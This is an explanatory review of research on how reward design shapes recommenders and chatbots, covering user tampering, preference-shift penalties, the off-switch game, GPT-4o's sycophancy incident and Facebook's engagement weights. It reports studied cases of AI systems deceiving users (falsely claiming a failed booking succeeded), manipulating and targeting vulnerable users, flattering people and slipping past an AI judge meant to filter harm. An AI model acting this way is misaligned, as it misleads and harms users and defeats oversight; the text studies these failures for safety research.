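Designers want the agent to use the direct path. In user tampering, the agent uses the path through the user's opinions, which it never observes. For example, two students might click on the same three articles about campus politics, one out of interest and the other because friends appear in the photographs. Their click records are identical, but they will probably respond differently to an article about national politics.

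Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering "learnable" if the agent can affect a user's opinions and would get more reward by doing so. They say an agent "exploits" tampering if it sometimes recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend in a world where recommendations didn't affect opinions. Researchers can simulate such a world, but a company can't retrain its live feed in one.

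In their simulation, an agent makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Articles from the opposing side make users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a 75% chance. The researchers based this simplified rule on evidence that opposing views can sometimes polarise people.

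Suppose eight right-wing articles are enough to bring this user to the limit. Showing only left-wing articles yields 30 × 0.4 = 12 expected clicks. Showing eight right-wing articles followed by 22 left-wing ones yields 0.8 + 16.5 = 17.3. With these numbers, polarising the user produces more expected clicks only if the session lasts at least 15 recommendations.

The agent learned through Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action. It learned to spend roughly the first quarter of a session finding out which side the user was on, the second quarter showing mostly the opposing side, and the rest showing the user's own side. It did the same with new users who had different starting opinions. It did not try to polarise the centrist, because it could not gain from doing so in the simulation.

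A much cruder policy earned similar rewards. It chose at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly produced the manipulative policy even though a safer one did about as well. But the small difference in reward suggests that a modest penalty could have changed the outcome, if anyone had a way to detect tampering.

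### Why remedies for reward tampering do not carry over

Researchers had already proposed remedies for reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with its own reward function. A recommender that changes its users so that they click more does not alter its reward function, since each click still earns one point.

Several of the remedies assume that the agent's actions don't change the reward its designers intend, and that the situations the agent observes carry no information about that reward. Neither condition suits a recommender, because its recommendations influence the user's opinions and it has to observe the user's responses to learn anything useful.

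Another remedy is to build a model of the user's original preferences and reward the agent for the engagement that this model predicts. The agent then gets no extra reward for changing the real user's preferences. However, someone who later became interested in politics would keep getting a feed based on their old preferences. Updating the model from the user's behaviour would solve that problem but bring back the agent's incentive to influence the user.

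### Incentives that short horizons hide

Tampering takes time to pay off, so restricting the agent to immediate rewards seems like a way to prevent it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* tests how reliable this safeguard is. In one test, an agent can give up half a point now to gain a full point in the next round. An agent that maximises only its immediate reward should never make this trade.

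Ordinary learners passed the test. The researchers then trained many learners in parallel and repeatedly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Large populations often learned to invest, because learners that had invested earlier were now scoring well. Even without such selection, Q-learning failed in three of five runs with γ set to zero. It tended to repeat its last action, so investing often coincided with the payoff from a previous investment, and the method attributed that payoff to the current one.

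The researchers also simulated a news recommender. Showing users a type of article increased their interest in it, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. The recommender was scored on how well it predicted clicks, so it could raise its score by making users more predictable or by losing the unpredictable ones. With selection among learners, accuracy improved faster, and users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the user base had usually shrunk to a single type.

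The designers built these effects into the simulation, and users also changed without the selection step, so the experiment can't show how often this happens on real platforms. Among the less accurate recommenders, selection was associated with smaller changes in users.

One proposed fix was to rotate the learners among several copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment would benefit another. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

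### Penalising changes in preferences

A designer can also directly penalise changes in users' tastes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, train a model on users' past choices to predict how a new recommender would change their tastes. The designer can then compare the predicted changes with ones that seem safe.

They use two reference points: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed with a random feed, which they call "natural". The reward function becomes:

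**R = engagement + a × (value by initial preferences) + b × (value by natural preferences)**

The weights a and b play a role similar to λ's. If the agent gives someone a taste for outrage and then satisfies it, engagement rises but the other two terms may fall. The researchers set both weights to 1 and tested the method on simulated users:

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Total |
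|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by moving users towards tastes that made them more predictable. Users would initially have placed almost no value on what they ended up choosing. The penalty largely prevented this but cut engagement by 30%. The researchers call this reduction slight, but few companies would agree. The penalised recommender's high total is partly to be expected, because it was trained to maximise that total.

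These recommenders learned directly from the simulated users. A real platform would probably have to train on its predictive model instead. When the researchers did this, the penalised recommender still scored 15.52 with the simulated users, against 3.36 for the unpenalised one, but the predictive model had predicted 7.17 for the unpenalised recommender. The model ranked the two correctly but made the manipulative one look much safer than it was.

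### Which changes are legitimate?

One objection is that all recommendation changes people. A good music feed broadens someone's taste, and a news article may change a reader's mind by presenting better evidence. Penalising every change would discourage these beneficial ones too, so a penalty needs a baseline for legitimate change. A random feed is a poor baseline, since nobody's tastes develop naturally by watching random videos.

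*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how hard it is to choose a baseline. In its example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. The first one he sees earns the agent −100, but it turns him into a believer who values each later one at +100. By the third, the total is positive, so an agent that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him.

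Most people would object to this, but the researchers point out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same numbers. For instance, Bob might hate his first piano lesson and love all the later ones. The mathematics alone therefore can't distinguish education from manipulation.

They compare eight possible objectives for the agent and find problems with all of them. Five of these differ mainly in whose judgement counts:

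| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | The agent gains by making the user easier to please |
| The user at the end | The agent can ignore everything the user wanted before |
| The user at the start | The user may be unable to change their mind |
| The user as they would have been without the agent | The agent can't help the user improve on that path |
| Every version the user could become | Often, only doing nothing satisfies them all |

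Long and short horizons both carry risks. Carroll and colleagues prove that in a model with two possible sets of preferences, where a change from one to the other can't be reversed, influencing the user is always optimal over a long enough horizon if it leads to a higher average reward. A short horizon instead favours clickbait.

This is a strong argument against looking for one correct baseline, but a penalty can still be useful without one. A company could flag a recommender that moves many people far from where they would be under several reasonable baselines, then have someone examine the change. The researchers note that people help one another acceptably without a complete theory of whose preferences count.

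### When an agent has reason to accept "stop"

The penalties above are meant to limit what the agent does to the user. It would also help if the agent treated a user's "stop" as useful information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when an agent would do this. In the game, an agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to stop it. The agent aims to benefit the person but doesn't know exactly what the person wants.

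Suppose a companion chatbot could start a new conversation late at night. It estimates a 60% chance that this would be worth 10 to the user and a 40% chance that it would be worth −10. Switching off is worth 0. If the user always makes the right choice, the other options are worth:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The agent does better by waiting, because the user will stop the conversation exactly when continuing would be harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the user chooses rationally, and is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could either help or harm. If the agent is certain which it will do, it gains nothing by waiting.

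If the user makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e. This falls below 2 when e is more than 0.4, and the agent would then do better to ignore the user. That can be sensible, as in the researchers' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, but it also gives an agent that underestimates its users a reason to overrule them.

Later work relaxes the original assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human error, and shows that the agent's choice depends on just five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider people with limited reasoning ability and find that the agent still leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

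An agent rewarded for engagement does not meet this condition, because its goal is to maximise minutes of use and the agent learns nothing from "stop" about whether more minutes are good. Suppose continuing adds 10 minutes and the user, if asked, would stop the chatbot 40% of the time. Continuing without asking earns 10, while asking first earns an expected 6. If each "stop" also carries a penalty of 5, asking first earns an expected 4, so the penalty gives the agent more reason to avoid asking.

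Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that making an agent too uncertain about the user's interests leads it to defer readily but accomplish less. Their game covers only one decision, and the user's choice is the agent's only new information. An agent with other sources of information might disable the off switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

Even an agent that always accepts "stop" may do little to help a compulsive user. Suppose the user in the late-night example allows every good conversation but stops only a quarter of the harmful ones. Waiting is then worth 6 − 3 = 3, so the agent still asks, but three-quarters of the harmful conversations go ahead. The game also leaves out changes in the user's wishes. If earlier conversations have made the user want the late-night chat, the user will not say "stop", and the agent will take that as approval.

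## Chatbots trained on approval and engagement

Developers can train a chatbot on users' approval, such as a thumbs-up for one reply, or on engagement, such as longer conversations and return visits. Both signals can reward a chatbot for pleasing people in ways that don't benefit them.

### From a click to a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. Engineers start with a language model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on examples of good replies. They then use reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to produce replies that score well on several reward signals. These signals include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the chatbot's behaviour, as λ shapes a feed's.

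User signals, such as a thumbs-up or another message, exist only for replies that someone has already read. To score new replies, a company can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the signal from the conversation. The company can then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores higher. A quicker method, called best-of-N, doesn't change the chatbot. The chatbot writes N replies, and the software sends the one that the reward model scores highest.

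Best-of-N can still greatly change what users see. Suppose one in five of a companion chatbot's replies is clingy, and the reward model always prefers a clingy reply. With one reply to choose from, 20% of the messages users receive are clingy. This rises to 59% with four replies and 97% with sixteen.

### Chai's tests

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used best-of-N, choosing from four replies. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Chai had fine-tuned it on novels because training it on ordinary dialogue made it bland.

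The reward model learned from past conversations on the app. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages after it. In a conversation with ten replies, the first eight therefore counted as successes and the last two as failures, whether the user left out of boredom or because it was bedtime.

Another version predicted whether the user would accept a reply or press a button to get a different one. A third predicted whether both good outcomes would happen. Chai gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared them with users who had the same chatbot and no reward model:

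| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users were still active on day 30 without a reward model, a 30% increase would raise that to 13%. The margin of error on retention is about 4.5 percentage points in each row.

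The reward that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Avoiding requests for a different reply, which are a small form of complaint, kept more users than prolonging their chats did. A company that wants to keep its users therefore has some reason to look beyond conversation length.

User ratings were a different target from engagement. Users gave the maximum of four stars to 84% of the messages they rated, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only about 1%, within the margin of error. A model that predicted ratings of three stars or more lengthened them by about 10%.

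None of these rewards included a penalty for harm, and Irvine and colleagues report no measure of users' wellbeing. Their tests are good evidence that a simple reward model can increase engagement with a companion chatbot, but they don't show whether the people who stayed were enjoying themselves or becoming dependent.

### How an added reward changed GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. OpenAI said the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

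The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user ratings can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift, but it does not blame the ratings alone.

This is dilution, and it can happen without anyone lowering the weight on the original safeguard. Suppose a primary reward favours an honest reply over a flattering one, and engineers consider adding two new signals that each lean slightly the other way:

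| Reward | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Primary + user ratings | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| Primary + another new signal | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| All three | 1.70 | 1.75 |

If an engineer tested each addition separately, the honest reply would score higher. With both additions, the flattering reply scores higher, although the primary reward still counts for as much as before. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights, but the company did report that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

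OpenAI's checks before launch did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. The A/B test relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If people like flattery, such a test will favour the same replies as a reward based on ratings, so it was badly suited to catching this mistake.

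In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a later post-mortem, it promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, to let behaviour or personality problems block a launch even when A/B results look good, and to try some models on volunteers first. These are sensible responses, but the explanation of what went wrong is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment that removed only the ratings reward.

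### Training a chatbot on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran this kind of training themselves to see what a chatbot would learn to do for a thumbs-up. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. Each round of their experiment had four steps:

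1. The chatbot talked to simulated users, played by a language model.
2. A language model rated each reply from 1 to 10, as the user might.
3. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as having a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as having a thumbs-down.
4. They trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the first group and fewer like the second, then started again with the new version.

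They created about 128,000 opening situations across four settings:

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to give in to a harmful urge, such as gambling | Encouragement | To encourage the user, even towards violence or theft |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
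| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
| A user asks a political question that reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The original model behaved well in almost all of these situations, apart from some cases in the third setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on.

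### Targeting 2% of users

Most people would not approve of a counsellor encouraging their addiction, so the researchers repeated the first setting with a mixed population in which only the vulnerable users rewarded encouragement. Each user had a short profile, like the notes a chatbot might keep in its memory, and the vulnerable users' profiles hinted that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It still did so when the profiles did not describe anyone as gullible.

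A little arithmetic shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users reward encouragement and the rest reward sound advice, with 1 point for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down:

| Policy | 980 other users | 20 vulnerable users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | +980 | −20 | 960 |
| Encouragement for everyone | −980 | +20 | −960 |
| Encouragement for the 20 only | +980 | +20 | 1,000 |

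A chatbot that treated all users alike would give sound advice. If it can tell users apart, it gets more reward by giving vulnerable users harmful advice, and only 2% of its replies are then harmful. A penalty of more than 2 points per harmful reply would remove the gain, provided the harm signal detected those replies.

### Safeguards that backfired

One of the two safeguards Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety data, in which people had preferred harmless replies, into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training material. But it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. Those tests were poor at detecting the harmful behaviour anyway. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored no differently from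 the original model.

The other safeguard used a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge to remove conversations that looked harmful before each round of training. The researchers tried several versions, including one with written principles, one with a five-point scale and one that used the rejected replies as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently best.

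In the booking setting, the judge stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to raise doubts about the trip, for example by mentioning the weather at the destination. The user left without a ticket and unaware of the error, and the judge did not flag this. In the counselling and political settings, the judge removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot learned to behave badly from the borderline conversations that remained. As with a feed's harm classifier, training favoured the harmful behaviour that the judge missed.

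The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, so it could easily have reassured a developer who relied on it to find bad intentions.

These results come from simulations in which the researchers decided what users would reward. The booking tool always failed, and harmful choices tended to lead to pleasant experiences. The experiment therefore shows that training can find and exploit a weakness in user feedback, but not how many real people have that weakness. In a concurrent study, Wen and colleagues found that language models trained on human feedback learned to convince real evaluators that wrong answers were right, which makes the general idea more credible.

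The main model was also very small by current standards. The same behaviours emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but a much larger model might resist bad incentives better or manipulate people more skilfully. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, because training was unstable over longer ones, so the experiment provides little evidence about companions that influence someone over months.

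### When preference training amplifies sycophancy

Companies also train chatbots on the preferences of people who compare pairs of replies. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such training makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In their idealised model, training changes the probability of each reply according to:

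**new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)**

β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees 20% of the time. The effect of training depends on which kind of reply the reward favours:

| β | Agreement if the reward favours agreeing by 1 | Agreement if the reward favours correcting by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
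| 1 | 40% | 8% |
| 2 | 65% | 3% |

The same training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy. It has little effect if the original model already gives the correct answer a high probability. A model that agreed 0.1% of the time before training would agree only 0.7% of the time at β = 2, even if the reward favoured agreement.

The average reward reliably predicts the effect of training only when training is weak. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99 in 100 agreeing replies score 0 and the other scores 10. Corrections score higher on average, and under weak training (β = 0.1) agreement falls from 20% to 19%. Under stronger training (β = 1), the rare high score dominates and agreement rises to 95%. A developer who tested the reward with weak training could miss this rise.

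To see how often real reward models give agreement a higher score than correction, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models. The replies that agreed scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Best-of-N selection increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

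Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty that would prevent training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. In the example where agreeing replies score 1 point more, the penalty is 1 point. They did not test this penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who made replies less sycophantic by subtracting a measure of agreement. Agreement is hard to detect because a chatbot can endorse a belief through what it leaves out, and training may favour replies that the detector misjudges.

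It is less clear that human preferences are the main source of the problem. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study by researchers at Meta, point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. They examined three sets of human comparisons and calculated how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one:

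| Dataset | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters) | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteer users) | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and much of it concerned claims that deserved agreement. But the large figure for Chatbot Arena is worrying, because it concerns disputes in which a friend might need to tell the user they are wrong. A reward model trained on many valid claims could also learn to favour agreement in general, even with false claims. This would reconcile the weak human preference with the behaviour of the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested.

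Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to grade replies, and the instructions given to these models can also introduce sycophancy. The Meta researchers asked a model to write grading rules for 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony. One set of rules rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained to emphasise these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the rules emphasised the opposite values. The researchers had chosen values likely to increase sycophancy, and 20 randomly chosen values had no consistent effect.

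Personal information had a larger effect without any further training. Placing a matching profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so developers can evidently reduce it a great deal. The profiles and test questions were synthetic, and real chatbots may have less complete information about their users.

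### What flattery does to the person asking

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how sycophantic AI affects people. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's actions 51% of the time on average.

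The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in such a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. These are the differences that sycophancy made on seven-point scales:

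| | Imagined dispute, reply style varied | Imagined dispute, stated author varied | Real dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, but still considerable for a single conversation. Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that a human had written the reply changed the effects.

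People rated the sycophantic replies as better and trusted the chatbot more. In the live chat, they were also 13% more willing to return with similar questions. This is the clearest evidence that a reward for approval or return visits could favour flattery, although the researchers measured intended rather than actual returns.

The experiments compared replies that took the user's side with replies that disapproved of the user. They had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as support. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism rather than flattery. All the participants were in the United States, and the experiments did not track whether they apologised to the other person.

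### Companions and loneliness

The evidence on long-term use is much less consistent. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of chatbot use by researchers at OpenAI and MIT. They randomly assigned 981 people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They found no significant effects on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. This is somewhat reassuring about voices and topics, but the trial only compared ways of using a chatbot, so it could not show the effects of using one instead of doing something else. It also did not vary the reward used in training.

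*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. People who mainly wanted companionship reported lower wellbeing than other users (regression coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). This association was stronger among those who used the service intensively or confided in it more. Across all users, however, more intensive use was associated with higher wellbeing.

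These associations were measured at one point in time. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, so low wellbeing could lead to companion use as well as result from it. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse, but the data don't show that this was the cause.

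Studies that follow people over time give slightly better evidence. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Greater use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later when loneliness was measured with a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, chatbot use did not predict later connection, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because those users had less contact with other people.

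Short-term results are more favourable. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* reports experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared Reddit users' posts before and after they started using companion chatbots, with similar users as a control group. The chatbot users' posts became more emotionally expressive and more focused on relationships, but also contained more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts.

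A companion chatbot could plausibly comfort someone each evening while slowly replacing friendships that would help them more. Current evidence fits this explanation, but it also fits lonely people simply choosing companions and getting some relief from them.

### Which companies reward engagement?

Writers often state as fact that companies train chatbots to maximise engagement. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) makes this claim in a study of 18 people who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Participants described comfort as well as dependence and one-sided validation, but their accounts can't show what the chatbots were trained to maximise. The paper also attributes to OpenAI's post-mortem a phrase that appears in neither of the company's 2025 posts. Dora Zhao told Stanford HAI that companions are designed to promote engagement, but the survey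 of Character.AI users did not examine how the company trains its models.

There is limited public evidence that companies train chatbots to maximise engagement. Chai has published rewards that directly predicted whether a conversation would continue. OpenAI has acknowledged training on user ratings and looking at usage patterns in A/B tests, which is a weaker connection to engagement than training a model to prolong conversations. The Meta experiment with rules for supportiveness suggests that a company can also produce a sycophantic chatbot without rewarding engagement.

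Bad behaviour is also an unreliable clue to the reward a chatbot was trained on. In the audit of companion apps' replies to goodbyes, five apps produced manipulative replies. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, even though it has documented its engagement rewards more openly than any other company.

A direct test would randomly assign people to chatbots trained on different rewards, then measure their wellbeing as well as their use. Chai's experiment had random assignment, thousands of real users and a month of follow-up. It lacked only a wellbeing questionnaire, which people in both groups would need to answer even if they had stopped using the app.

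## How companies set and weaken penalties

Even a company that measures its users' wellbeing has to decide what to do when a safer version of its product is less engaging. Usually, a team proposes a penalty and runs an A/B test, and managers then keep the penalty, shrink it or drop it. If they reject every penalty that greatly reduces engagement, the company is still maximising engagement, even if its reward function includes other penalties.

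### Guardrail metrics and launch reviews

Companies that run many A/B tests usually pick a main metric for each change to improve, along with several guardrail metrics that the change must not worsen by more than a set amount if it is to launch. At a launch review, engineers and managers use the results to decide whether to release the change to everyone.

Suppose a team wants to reduce harmful exposures, but the company won't accept a drop of more than 0.2% in visits. The team tests three penalty weights:

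| λ | Harmful exposures | Visits | Within the guardrail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4% | −0.05% | Yes |
| 300 | −12% | −0.18% | Yes |
| 1,000 | −40% | −0.70% | No |

The team launches the version with λ = 300 and gives up most of the possible reduction in harm. This is a constrained problem like the ones described earlier, but the constraint protects engagement. A guardrail on harm would instead block changes that made the feed more engaging but also more harmful.

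Guardrails on harm are harder to enforce because harm signals are rarer and so noisier. Suppose a test can measure visits to within 0.1% but user reports only to within 5%. A change that raises reports by 3% will usually pass if the company blocks only statistically significant increases. Ten such launches would raise reports by 34%. A company can guard against this by requiring evidence that any increase is below a set limit, or by withholding a year's changes from a small group of users and comparing them with everyone else.

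Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal plan for countries at risk of violence, proposed three ways to slow the spread of reshared posts. The team planned to judge them by their effects on both inflammatory content and misinformation, and on "core growth metrics", including the number of visits, which Facebook calls sessions. The plan does not state how large a drop in visits would have been acceptable.

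### Facebook's point system

Facebook's internal decisions are unusually well documented because Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed company records to American authorities in 2021. Facebook's parent company renamed itself Meta that October.

In late 2017, people were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than before. Facebook responded by rebuilding its feed around "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, a weighted count of how people responded to one another's posts. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the main weights for early 2018:

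| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment of about five different words could count as significant. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on how the two people were connected, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A furious paragraph-long comment from a stranger was therefore worth 9 points, the same as likes from 30 strangers.

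Staff had little more than a month to choose the weights. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also used past experiments to estimate how many more posts people would write if they got extra likes or comments, so the weights partly reflected what would keep people posting. A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the company had tested three strengths of the scale before launch.

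Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said publicly that the change would improve wellbeing and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that internal memos also gave the decline in engagement as a reason. In tests that August, the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. But many of the users Facebook surveyed that summer felt that their feeds had got worse.

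Facebook's researchers concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices. One Polish political party's social media team estimated that the change in weighting had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%. Parties have an interest in blaming the platform for their own tactics, but Facebook's data scientists reached a similar conclusion about publishers.

Meaningful social interactions (MSI) was hard to correct because Facebook used the metric both to rank posts and to judge whether the ranking was working. Suppose angry arguments supply 5% of MSI points. A ranking change that removes half of those arguments lowers MSI by 2.5%, unless other interactions replace them. The change then looks like a failure at the launch review, even if users prefer the new feed.

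### The weight on anger

In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that "angry" reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, trace how the company changed the weights, measured in likes:

| | "Angry" | "Love" and "sad" |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 |
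| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Facebook could have acted sooner. In 2019, staff proposed giving the reactions different weights, which they considered easier than building a system to identify toxic comments, but the company cancelled the worldwide version at the last minute. Harm was not the only consideration when staff finally chose the new weight. According to a July 2020 proposal that Metz quotes, they had discussed with the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

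After Facebook cut the weight on "angry" reactions to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change. Facebook raised the weights on "love" and "sad" at the same time, so the cut may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the company could evidently have reduced the harm earlier with little or no loss of engagement.

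Critics objected to how the press covered this. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* notes that all five new reactions started at five points, so Facebook had not singled out anger for a reward, although the Washington Post's headline implied that it had. (Techdirt also claims that only "angry" fell to four points in 2018, but Metz reports that all reactions still had the same weight in December 2019.) The Cato Institute adds that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" had far more influence overall.

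Both criticisms are fair. According to a 2020 document, people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times. Even at five points each, the angry clicks would have added only about 2.1 billion points, compared with 63 billion from likes. But a feed ranks posts individually, so angry clicks can still decide the rank of a post that attracts mostly anger.

Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, many of which had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to limit the damage, but neither he nor Stone disputed the weights in his reply.

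### Demotions that did not demote

Facebook also had penalties, called demotions, which typically halved a post's score. The average post scored a few hundred, so losing half was usually enough to push a post far down the feed. In 2019, however, a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts scored as high as a billion. Halving such a score leaves 500 million, which still puts the post at the top.

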